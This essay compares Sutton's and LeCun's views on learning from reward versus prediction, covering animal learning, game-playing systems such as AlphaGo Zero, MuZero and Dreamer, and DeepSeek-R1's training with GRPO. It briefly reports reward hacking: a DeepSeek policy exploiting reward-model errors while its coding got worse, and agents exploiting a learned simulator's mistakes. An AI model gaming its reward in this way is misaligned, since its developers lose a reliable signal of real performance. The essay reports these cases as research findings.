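Both men also think language models are insufficient, though LeCun is harsher about them. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

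Sutton and LeCun both cite Moravec's paradox to explain what is missing. The paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Both also compare machines with animals. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes LeCun as well known for arguing that language models can't reach the intelligence of a cat. Sutton uses squirrels as his example, because he admires how they get into bird feeders whatever obstacles people put in the way.

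LeCun now also shares Sutton's main complaint. He, Dupoux and Malik wrote in 2026 that AI models "learn essentially nothing" once deployed. They also cite Silver and Sutton's essay on the era of experience for the concern that a system can't get beyond what people already know if it never interacts with its environment.

Four disagreements remain.

| Question | Sutton | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| What should a world model predict? | The results of whole ways of behaving, including their reward | Abstract descriptions of what follows an action, at several levels of detail |
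| Where do goals come from? | A reward the agent receives | Cost functions inside the agent |
| How does the machine choose an action? | By a learned policy, which planning improves | By searching for a plan, with RL to correct errors |
| Where should learning begin? | With the agent's own experience | With large amounts of recorded video |

### What should a world model predict?

Sutton criticised current work on world models in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he said it was extremely narrow to treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator, and that a model should be able to answer a question such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

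LeCun agrees with most of this, since he thinks a world model should not be a simulator. He told Manyika that one could in principle describe their conversation using quantum field theory, but that psychology would be far more practical. He wants machines to learn a similar hierarchy of descriptions. Sutton's criticism therefore applies better to companies that build simulators than to LeCun's plans. But it does apply to the robots described in the third section, whose models predict the results of a few arm movements and could not be used to answer a question about a job.

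They differ more over what the model should leave out. LeCun told Manyika that a JEPA's representation should contain as much information about the input as possible while still allowing predictions. OaK, Sutton's planned architecture, instead keeps the features that prove useful to the agent. Suppose a patch of sunlight moves slowly across the kitchen wall, and the cup has a fine crack. The sunlight is easy to predict but hardly matters for the robot's task, while the crack, which takes up a few pixels, determines whether the cup will hold hot tea. Training a system only to predict does little to make it favour the crack over the sunlight. An agent that learns from reward can learn that the crack matters, though it may have to spill some tea first.

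### Do goals come from rewards or from costs?

In the 2022 paper that sets out his design, LeCun wrote that he wanted machines "whose behavior is driven by intrinsic objectives", instead of by external rewards or supervision. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes this passage in a summary of the paper. Mathematically, the contrast is slight. If the cost at each step is the reward with its sign reversed, $c_t = -r_t$, then

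$$\arg\min_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

so the policy with the lowest expected cost is the one with the highest expected return. The word "external" doesn't separate the two men either. Sutton told Patel that an animal's reward is to avoid pain and gain pleasure, which arise in its own body.

In practice, the two approaches differ in when the machine can calculate its reward or cost. A model-free reinforcement learner receives its reward after it acts and has to work out what caused it. LeCun's machine can apply its cost function to outcomes it has only predicted, so it could reject a plan that would scald somebody even if it had never scalded anyone. Sutton's agent could do this too, but only once its model had learned to predict the reward in such cases. LeCun's approach should therefore be safer in unfamiliar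 situations, provided the cost function recognises scalding. That is hard to guarantee when the machine has learned its own numerical representation of its surroundings.

LeCun's early slides divide the objective into a fixed safeguard, which he called the instinct, and a trainable part that estimates what the machine's human trainers value. The trainable part uses inverse RL, which infers a reward function from behaviour. So even in LeCun's design, people wouldn't have to write out every goal, and the machine would get some of its goals through a method from RL, the field he advises others to abandon.

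An internal objective can also fail. Dupoux and colleagues point out that animals evolved to reproduce but act on substitutes for that aim, such as play and exploration, and that these substitutes sometimes lead to addiction or self-harm. They warn that machines pursuing similar internal signals may have the same weakness.

### Should a machine learn its behaviour or search for it?

LeCun borrows psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking. In his slides, a "System 1" agent maps a state directly to an action and can't predict the effects of what it does, while a "System 2" agent plans. He classes agents based on language models as System 1 and his own as System 2.

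But search also depends on learning. LeCun told Manyika that a chess or Go program uses a neural network to score the possible moves and explores only the promising ones, because the number of possible games grows exponentially. He described RL as the method that corrects those scores by working backwards from the result. So at least in games, some of what he calls planning relies on a value function.

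Dupoux and colleagues review evidence that animals use both methods, switching between habits and deliberate planning depending on how stable the rewards are, how much the task changes and how well they have mastered it. A similar division would suit the kitchen robot, with search for unfamiliar tasks and stored reactions for familiar ones. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action, which may be acceptable for deciding where to put a cup but is far too slow for catching one. Sutton's agent could use both methods because it has a policy and a planner.

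### Where should learning begin?

LeCun's robots learn from a million hours of video before they take any actions. Sutton wants an agent to learn from its own actions, but he also expects most future agents to start with knowledge they didn't acquire themselves. He told Patel that a digital agent could learn about the world once and then be copied to give the next one a starting place, and that this would matter much more than learning from people. So he accepts a head start that comes from another agent's experience. The remaining question is whether recordings of people and places can also provide a good head start.

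LeCun and Sutton both defend their answers by pointing to animals and children. Developmental psychologists have studied some of these claims directly.

### Do animals learn by imitation?

Sutton told Patel that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation", and that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature. He said small children wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of which movements to make. He told Sequoia Capital that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but can't tell her how to move her muscles to say the word. Khurram Javed added that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a very different sound.

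Studies of motor babbling, in which infants try out movements and sounds, partly support this. Dupoux and colleagues report that infants' first vocal experiments don't resemble the speech they hear, and that children with hearing loss also experiment vocally. Children also roll and crawl before they walk, though the adults around them do neither.

But the same review contradicts Sutton's broader claim. Researchers have documented imitation in several species as well as in human children. A chimpanzee that sees another get food may get it a different way, which suggests it learned what was possible without copying the movements. Macaques and birds of the crow family switch between watching others and trying things themselves, depending on how new the task is and how well they are doing.

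Dupoux and colleagues explain why both observations can be true. An animal that watches another sees images, not the other's muscle commands, and its own body may be different. They call this the retargeting problem. The animal can solve it by aiming for the same result or by learning which of its own movements correspond to the ones it saw. Sutton is right that nobody supplies the muscle commands, so the learner still needs trial and error. But the demonstration gives it something to aim for. For example, a child who has heard "Paris" can tell whether her own attempt sounds right.

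A language model has no retargeting problem because it produces the same kind of tokens that it reads, so it can imitate far more directly than any animal. This difference from animal learning doesn't show that its training is worse. Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital that animal learning is an inspiration for AI, not a constraint on it.

### What do infants learn by watching?

LeCun's early slides list gravity and object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when out of sight, among the things people learn by observing the world. Infants do learn some things this way. According to Dupoux and colleagues, babies at six months can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have lost this ability with other species. Between six and twelve months, their hearing narrows to their native language in a similar way. Psychologists call this statistical learning,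 because infants pick up which sights and sounds are common around them, and they don't need a reward to do so.

Gravity is a weaker example. Infants are surprised by impossible events, which shows that they expect objects to behave in certain ways, but not how they acquired the expectation. They may have inherited part of it. Even before they can crawl, infants also have some control over what they learn from, unlike a model trained on a fixed set of videos. Newborns turn towards faces and speech, and infants attend longest to sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex.

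LeCun's example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is ambiguous in the same way. Someone driving beside a cliff knows what will happen if she turns the wheel the wrong way, whereas a learner without a world model would have to go over the edge many times to find out. The example is good evidence that people don't learn to drive by model-free RL alone. But before her first lesson, the teenager has spent 17 years walking, running and perhaps cycling, as well as watching from the passenger seat. Sutton could say that she built her world model through her own actions. The example can't show which account is right, because every ordinary teenager has both acted and watched.

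### Dopamine as a prediction error

Sutton has stronger biological evidence in the theory that dopamine carries the temporal-difference error. Suppose an animal unexpectedly receives juice, a reward of 1. It expected 0, so the error is $1 - 0 = 1$ and dopamine activity should rise. If a light always comes shortly before the juice, the animal learns to expect the reward when it sees the light. The error now occurs at the light, which arrives without warning, and the error at the juice is $1 - 1 = 0$. If the juice fails to come, the error is $0 - 1 = -1$, and activity should fall below its normal level.

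If this theory is right, evolution produced a learning method very close to the one Sutton developed for machines. That would support the view that RL is part of natural intelligence, but it wouldn't show how much of an animal's knowledge comes from reward. Infants learn to recognize the sounds of their native language by hearing it, which shows that brains also learn from patterns in what they sense. The dopamine signal is the difference between a prediction and what happened, so LeCun could cite it as further evidence that brains learn by predicting.

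### Culture and evolution

Patel raised an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich that is harder for Sutton to explain. To live in the Arctic, people had to learn how to make bait, find seals, kill them and prepare the meat without poisoning themselves. Henrich argues that no individual could reason out all these steps. Each generation had to imitate its elders and perhaps make small improvements, so the knowledge built up over many lifetimes.

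Sutton said he agreed with this account but called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning, prediction learning". He thinks that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. That may be true of the brain's machinery, but it seems much less true of what people can do with it, such as make semiconductors. Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital pointed out that the human brain has probably changed little in 10,000 years, while people have accumulated 10,000 years of knowledge.

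Javed answered that an agent's experience should include contact with human culture, from which it would learn as people do. That is reasonable, but in saying it he concedes that a capable machine may get much of its knowledge from people, which makes pretraining on human writing seem less strange. Pretraining still lacks something Henrich's hunters had, since they could see whether they had caught a seal, while a language model in pretraining gets no such check on whether what it has copied is true.

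Another reply to Sutton's squirrels is that evolution has already done the pretraining. Dupoux and colleagues note that every animal inherits a highly organised nervous system, rather than starting life with a random neural network, and that this affects what it can learn and how fast. Newborns' preference for faces, for example, is really a preference for a dark T shape on a light background, a simple rule that directs them towards useful data. A newborn squirrel is therefore a poor model for a machine that starts from nothing.

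This is a good argument for giving machines a head start, but a weaker one for using prediction to do it. Evolution kept the animals that survived and reproduced, which is closer to learning from reward than to learning to predict the next word in a text.

### Systems A, B and M

In 2026, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik proposed an architecture that would use both kinds of learning from the beginning. System A learns from observation, mainly by self-supervised prediction. System B learns from action, by adjusting its behaviour to reach goals. System M, for "meta-control", selects which of them learns, from what data, and when.

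System A helps System B by turning camera images into compact descriptions, so the robot doesn't have to learn to act from raw pixels. One earlier system, CURL, learned Atari games from such descriptions about as well as an agent given a handwritten description of the game's state. System A can also group movements into skills, which matters because a robot may have 200 to 300 independent ways of moving. Its world model lets System B plan instead of trying everything. Its prediction errors can also serve as a reward for curiosity, which sends the robot towards situations that System A can't yet predict well.

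System B helps in return by finding better data. Dupoux and colleagues quote the psychologist James Gibson: "We see in order to move and we move in order to see." System B can seek data deliberately, by turning the camera towards something System A predicts badly or by pushing an object to learn whether one event causes another. It can also gather data as a by-product of another task. A robot trying to wash cups, for example, will collect many observations of wet cups.

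Imitation shows how the parts would work together. Suppose the robot watches a person hang a cup on a hook.

1. Before this, the robot has played with objects. System B has moved them about, and System A has learned from the results what the robot's own movements do.
2. System M notices the person and directs the robot's attention to what she is doing. System A works out the sequence of actions from the images.
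3. System A translates those actions into changes that the robot could produce with its own arm.
4. System B practises until it can hang up the cup.

Most robot developers avoid the third step by having people operate the robot, which is how V-JEPA 2's robot data was collected. This gives the robot exact commands to learn from, but someone has to operate it for each demonstration.

System M receives a small set of signals, such as uncertainty, the sight of a face or a low battery, and opens or closes the connections between the other systems, the sensors and a memory of past events. It doesn't process images or choose arm movements itself. Dupoux and colleagues write this as a policy $\pi(a^m \mid s^m)$, where $s^m$ is the machine's internal condition and $a^m$ is a change in how it learns or acts. Their most striking example from nature is sleep, when the brain shuts off most movement and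 sensation while it replays memories and learns from them. A machine could do something similar by feeding stored or imagined events to Systems A and B.

In current AI, people do System M's job. Engineers collect the text for a language model, decide when pretraining should stop, and then start RL. The new proposal would automate these decisions, but System M's rules would stay fixed during the machine's lifetime. This is a new disagreement with Sutton, who said in Shanghai that the agent should have full power to define its own subproblems.

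### What remains unbuilt

Each system depends on the others, so none can start well alone. System A needs data from useful actions, System B needs good perception to act usefully, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues would solve this by imitating evolution. A set of numbers $\phi$, which plays the part of a genome, specifies the starting state of Systems A and B and the rules of System M:

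$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\, B_0{:}B_K) \quad \text{where} \quad (A_0, B_0, M) = \mathrm{Init}(\phi)$$

$$A_{i+1}, B_{i+1} = \mathrm{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \mathit{Env})$$

The first line describes the search for a better genome. The second describes one simulated life, in which A and B learn from an environment $\mathit{Env}$ under M's control. At the end of each life, a hand-written fitness function $\mathcal{L}$ scores how well the machine learned and acted, and the search uses these scores to change $\phi$. LeCun called reward the cherry on the cake because it supplies so little information, but in this design the outermost process, the genome search, gets a single score for an entire lifetime.

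Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of simulated lives. If one life took an hour to run, a million would take a single computer 114 years. It is also hard to build simulated worlds that run much faster than real time and are realistic enough to teach useful behaviour. Sutton's objection to synthetic data would apply here too, although these machines would keep learning once they reached the real world.

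Researchers have built parts of the design. Dreamer and MuZero combine learned world models with RL in games, and other systems choose their own training examples or switch between reacting and planning. Dupoux and colleagues know of no system that combines all the functions of System M, and they wrote in March 2026 that fully autonomous learners with a broad scope were probably decades away.

*TFGN* (2026), a paper on language models that continue pretraining without forgetting, describes an extension as the first use of the framework at the scale of a language model. In this extension, the network's own prediction errors help determine when it updates itself, which links a form of System A to a form of System M. The paper withholds the details of how this works. The extension also leaves out System B, so it doesn't test whether learning from observation and learning from action can improve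 each other.

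## What do games and simulated worlds show?

Reinforcement learning has had its clearest successes in games. A program can easily play millions of games, the rules determine what each move does, and the final score shows clearly who won. In a few cases, researchers also trained a second program on games played by humans, which allows a comparison between learning from reward and learning by imitation.

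### TD-Gammon

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. It took a position as its input and estimated the result, $Y$. For each side in turn, it scored every legal move and played the best one. After each move, Sutton's temporal-difference learning changed the network's parameters $w$:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

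If the estimate rises after a move, the update also raises the estimates for the positions that led to it. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly this credit fades. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the position three moves back gets about a third as much credit as the latest one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

At first Tesauro's backgammon network moved at random, and its games could last hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. They still ended, because backgammon pieces move only forwards unless an opponent hits them. The dice also forced the network into a wide range of positions. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a program playing itself might reach only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself.

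Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded expert games, with handcrafted inputs that described experts' concepts. His new network matched it after 200,000 games of self-play, although its only input was the number of pieces at each place on the board. When he added the handcrafted inputs, the network became far stronger than any previous program. Self-play could therefore replace expert games as training data, but the experts' concepts still improved the network's play.

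MIT's *TD-Gammon* reports that the backgammon program trained on 1.5 million games. Sutton told Patel that it beat the world's best players, but according to Tesauro's article, the latest version at the time lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

DeepMind's first Go programs began by learning from human games. For AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one network to predict experts' moves, then improved it by policy-gradient RL. It trained a second network to predict the winner of games the first played against itself, and combined both networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

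AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a board position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$, its estimate of the result. The network starts with random parameters and improves through a loop:

1. Before each move, the program searches through 1,600 simulated continuations. It favours moves that have turned out well so far in the search, and moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. The network evaluates each new position that the search reaches.
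2. The program counts how often the search chose each move, converts the counts into probabilities $\pi_a$, and uses these to pick its move.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

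The first term trains the value function on the result of the game. The second trains the policy to predict the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters small. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B 0.1. The search finds that A loses to a strong reply, and 80 per cent of the continuations it explores start with B. Training then moves the network's probability for B towards 0.8. In similar positions later, the search can concentrate on B from the start and look further ahead.

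This loop helps explain how a program can learn so much from a reward that carries at most one bit per game. The second term of the loss has the same form as the loss for next-token prediction, and it gives the network something to learn from at every move. The program works out the correct answers by searching, so no person has to supply them. It can search only because it has the rules and can calculate where each imagined move would lead.

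### Did human games help or hurt?

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it later beat that version 100 games to 0. But that score overstates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs trained on the same data, two changes to the network each added about 600 Elo points. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

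For a fairer comparison, AlphaGo Zero's developers also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero outplayed it within 24 hours. The result supports Sutton's claim that imitation limits a learner, but it doesn't show whether a program that starts with human games and continues with RL would face the same limit.

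AlphaGo Master provides a better test of whether human data helps. It used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but with human data and handcrafted inputs, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games, beat it 89 games to 11. So in Go, human data gave no lasting advantage. DeepMind could do without it because even random play produces a winner, so the program gets useful rewards from its first game.

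Search during play also raised the final network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. The lower rating was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. This fits LeCun's view that a machine should plan when it acts, although the network that guided the search had learned from wins and losses.

### AlphaZero

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Their program, AlphaZero, played a 100-game match against a leading program in each.

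| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 60, 0, 40 |

The training times are short because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games in parallel. During play, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and used its network to choose which were worth examining.

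The AlphaZero paper describes training the value function on the final outcome of each game. Sutton, however, told Patel that the original AlphaGo learned this way but AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning, the method for which he is best known. AlphaZero is therefore stronger evidence for learning from reward in general than for temporal-difference learning.

### Trials in the real world

LeCun objects that nobody can run the real world faster than real time. AlphaZero's chess training averaged about 1,400 games a second. If the robot from the first section needed 10 seconds for each attempt to lift a cup, 44 million attempts would take it 14 years of nonstop work. A fleet of robots could share the work, but somebody would have to put the cups back and replace worn motors.

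Sutton accepts that games have a special advantage. He told KDnuggets in 2017 that researchers had excellent planning algorithms, but only for cases where someone provides the model, such as the rules of a game. For the real world, he said, a machine would need the laws of physics and countless other facts, from how to walk to how people will respond to what it does.

### One network for each game

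Toby Ord cites these systems as a reason to suspect that RL produces only narrow skill. DeepMind's methods were general, but each trained network could play only the game it had practised. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, likewise explains that an AlphaZero network trained for chess can't play Go well.

AlphaZero is a poor test of Ord's suspicion because its designers trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters. The networks also took different inputs, with 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers for chess and 17 grids of 19 by 19 for Go.

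Sutton replied to Patel that an agent, like a person, has only one world. That world may contain chess and Atari games, but they are different states of it, not separate tasks. On this view, researchers should ask how well learning in one state improves behaviour in another, whether or not both belong to the same game. This answers the claim that RL is narrow in principle, but it doesn't supply an example of a broad agent. Sutton thinks people produce most of the good generalisation in current systems by trying different designs until one works.

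### MuZero learns its own rules

DeepMind's next system, MuZero, could plan without a copy of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero turns an image of the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers like the representations in LeCun's planners. For each imagined move, a learned model then predicts the next hidden state, the reward, the value and the likely next moves. MuZero runs AlphaZero's search on these predictions.

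MuZero remained superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on the Atari games, for which nobody had supplied rules that a planner could use. It learns a model and plans with it, so, like LeCun's robots, it is a counterexample to Sutton's remark that no system does this.

Like a JEPA, MuZero makes abstract predictions, but its training requires the hidden state only to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and moves. The state doesn't need enough information to redraw the board, and the model can ignore anything that doesn't affect those predictions, such as the sunlight on the kitchen wall. But MuZero still learned from very large numbers of trials.

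### DreamerV3 learns mainly by prediction

Danijar Hafner's Dreamer systems draw much more of their knowledge from what the agent sees. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced the third version, DreamerV3, which *Nature* published in 2025. Its world model compresses each image $x_t$ into a representation $z_t$, keeps a memory $h_t$ of earlier events, and learns partly by lowering the loss

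$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t)$$

The first term trains the model to reconstruct the image, the second to predict the reward $r_t$, and the third to predict whether the episode will continue, $c_t$. Other terms train it to predict the next representation from the agent's action.

The agent alternates between collecting real experience and training on experience it simulates, much as Sutton's Dyna does. Each simulation starts from a situation the agent has met and runs about 16 steps ahead. A value function estimates the rewards beyond that point, and RL adjusts the policy to gain more reward. When the agent acts in the game, it follows the policy directly, without searching.

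With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 did better than a range of specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. Its best-known result came from Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a three-dimensional world and make tools. Getting a diamond requires obtaining 12 items in sequence, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. DreamerV3 was the first system to do so without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons, although the researchers made blocks easier to break.

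Each agent trained on one graphics processor for nine days. OpenAI's earlier system, VPT, had also obtained diamonds, but it first learned to imitate human players and then used RL on 720 processors for nine days. Human examples were therefore unnecessary in Minecraft, as in Go.

The researchers then used 14 tasks to test which signals had shaped the model's representations. They prevented reward and value predictions from changing the representations in one version, and image reconstruction from doing so in another. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction, the unsupervised signal. Hafner and colleagues point out that most earlier RL algorithms, including MuZero, relied mainly on reward and value predictions.

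The DreamerV3 result is some of the best evidence from within RL for LeCun's cake analogy, in which prediction accounts for most learning and reward for very little, because an agent with a goal learned its visual representations mostly by prediction. Reward still trained the policy and value function in both versions of the agent, so the result doesn't show that the agent could have done without it. DreamerV3 also reconstructs pixels, which LeCun advises against, so it doesn't support everything he says about prediction.

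### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

DreamerV3 learned by playing Minecraft. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, asked whether an agent could get diamonds without playing at all until its final test. Their system, Dreamer 4, had only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions. It learned in three phases:

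1. A world model learned to predict the next frames of the recordings from earlier frames and actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, and to predict when a task was complete.
3. RL improved the policy inside the world model. An imagined action became more likely if it led to a better outcome than the value function had estimated, and less likely otherwise. A penalty kept the policy close to the one learned by imitation.

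Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters, and its developers trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's chips. They tested the agent in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each, giving it the tasks in a fixed order. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of the worlds and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. A version of Google's Gemma 3 trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. VPT without RL rarely got past making sticks, although it had trained on about 100 times as much video.

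Further comparisons show that both kinds of learning helped. Among agents trained only by imitation, the one built on the world model did better than the one built on Gemma 3, even though Gemma had been trained on far more data. Learning to predict video had taught the network things that helped it act. Adding RL then raised the success rate, especially on the hardest items. The agent also reached each item sooner, since imitation alone could not teach it which of the players' habits wasted time.

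The world model needed few recorded actions. The researchers trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours of it. On one measure of how accurately it predicted the effects of actions, this produced 85 per cent of the improvement that came from having all the actions, and on another it produced the full improvement. The model also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in parts of the game where it had seen only video. LeCun's plan to learn mostly from video and then add a little robot data depends on this kind of result.

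Still, 0.7 per cent is only seven diamonds in 1,000 hours of play. The model's memory covers less than ten seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason in its simulation. An agent that kept learning as it played, as Sutton recommends, could find and correct such errors, but Dreamer 4 stopped learning before it entered the real game.

### From simulators to real machines

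RL has also worked on physical equipment when engineers could simulate it well. Jeen cites systems that control the plasma in nuclear fusion reactors more precisely than controllers designed by people. Physicists know the equations for plasma, so engineers can train an agent in simulation before it controls the reactor. Setting up such a simulator can take an engineer months or years.

Researchers don't have such equations for most machines, so they have to learn a simulator from data. Jeen warns that a learned simulator is only approximately right, and can be badly wrong in situations outside its data. RL makes this worse because it searches for whatever behavior earns the most reward, including behavior that exploits the simulator's mistakes. For example, if a simulated cup sticks slightly to a robot's fingers, the robot may learn to lift it with an open hand, which earns full reward in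 simulation but fails with a real cup.

Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from human behaviour offers some protection against this, since few people in the recordings would lift a cup that way, but it also discourages good methods that nobody has demonstrated. Starting with demonstrations is also safer for robots, because a half-trained policy can endanger the machine and people nearby, whereas a beginner's mistakes in Go do no damage.

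Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also trained their world model on recordings of a robot. People could steer the imagined arm in real time, making it pick up objects, turn over a bowl and move a towel. This showed that the model had learned a good deal about physical objects, but not that a policy trained inside it would work on the real arm, where the errors Jeen describes would matter most.

### When is reward enough by itself?

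Tesauro anticipated much of this in 1995. He listed robot control and financial trading as possible uses of temporal-difference learning, but warned that both might lack the features that made backgammon easy. A game program can simulate its whole environment, generate unlimited experience and choose its next position directly from a list of legal moves, whereas a robot has to learn which position its motor commands will produce. He advised researchers to begin with problems they could simulate.

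The later systems show what happens as these advantages disappear. AlphaGo Zero had exact rules, games that were easy to simulate and a clear score, and it needed no human examples. MuZero planned without being given the rules, but its trials were still easy to run and clearly scored. DreamerV3 faced rarer rewards in a more complicated world, and learned most of its representation by predicting what it saw. Dreamer 4 had no trials of its own and depended on thousands of hours of human play. These systems also differ in size, method and difficulty of task, so the comparison isn't controlled. But the pattern fits the arithmetic in the second section, because a learner that can't get many rewards has to get its information somewhere else.

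Even AlphaGo Zero didn't learn from reward in the narrowest sense, because the rules and the search turned each game's single result into a target for every move. Outside games, mathematics comes closest to meeting the same conditions. As Sutton pointed out to Sequoia Capital, the proof checker Lean determines what follows from each step. DeepMind's AlphaProof uses RL to search for proofs that Lean can check. No comparable program can check whether a robot has cleaned a kitchen properly or predict which glass will break.

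## What does reinforcement learning add to a language model trained by prediction?

Language models are the largest systems that learn from both prediction and reward. Some of the conditions that made RL work in games also hold for language models, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code, but no program can score an essay as reliably. Developers therefore train these models in stages that use different signals, and researchers have measured what each stage changes.

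### From web text to an assistant

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its training stages in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. A base model like this has learned only to continue text. If a user asks it for the capital of France, it may answer or write five more quiz questions, because web pages contain both.

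Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same loss as in pretraining. This is imitation learning, and it teaches the model to reply to a request instead of continuing it.

In the third stage, RL from human feedback, a reward model scores the answers. DeepSeek replaced many of the human judgements with a language model's. It had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, in random order because language models can favour an answer for its position. It then trained the reward model on the 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. But a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. In one DeepSeek run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming-contest problems, so the company used this kind of reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in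 its final RL stage.

RL with verifiable rewards avoids that problem by checking each answer with a fixed rule. DeepSeek used only such rules for mathematics, code and logic when it trained R1-Zero, its first reasoning model.

### How GRPO turns eight answers into an update

DeepSeek's RL method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

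$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers, std is the standard deviation of their rewards, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer $i$. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. Training makes every token in the two correct answers more probable and every token in the six wrong ones less probable.

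If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so a rarer success has a larger effect. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the value of each unfinished answer. This network is usually about as large as the model, and it is hard to train accurately when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward. The RL behind R1 therefore uses neither a learned value function nor Sutton's temporal-difference learning.

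Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Training raises $J$. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a correct answer gets no further credit once it is 1.2 times as probable as when it was written. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model differs from a reference copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

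### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

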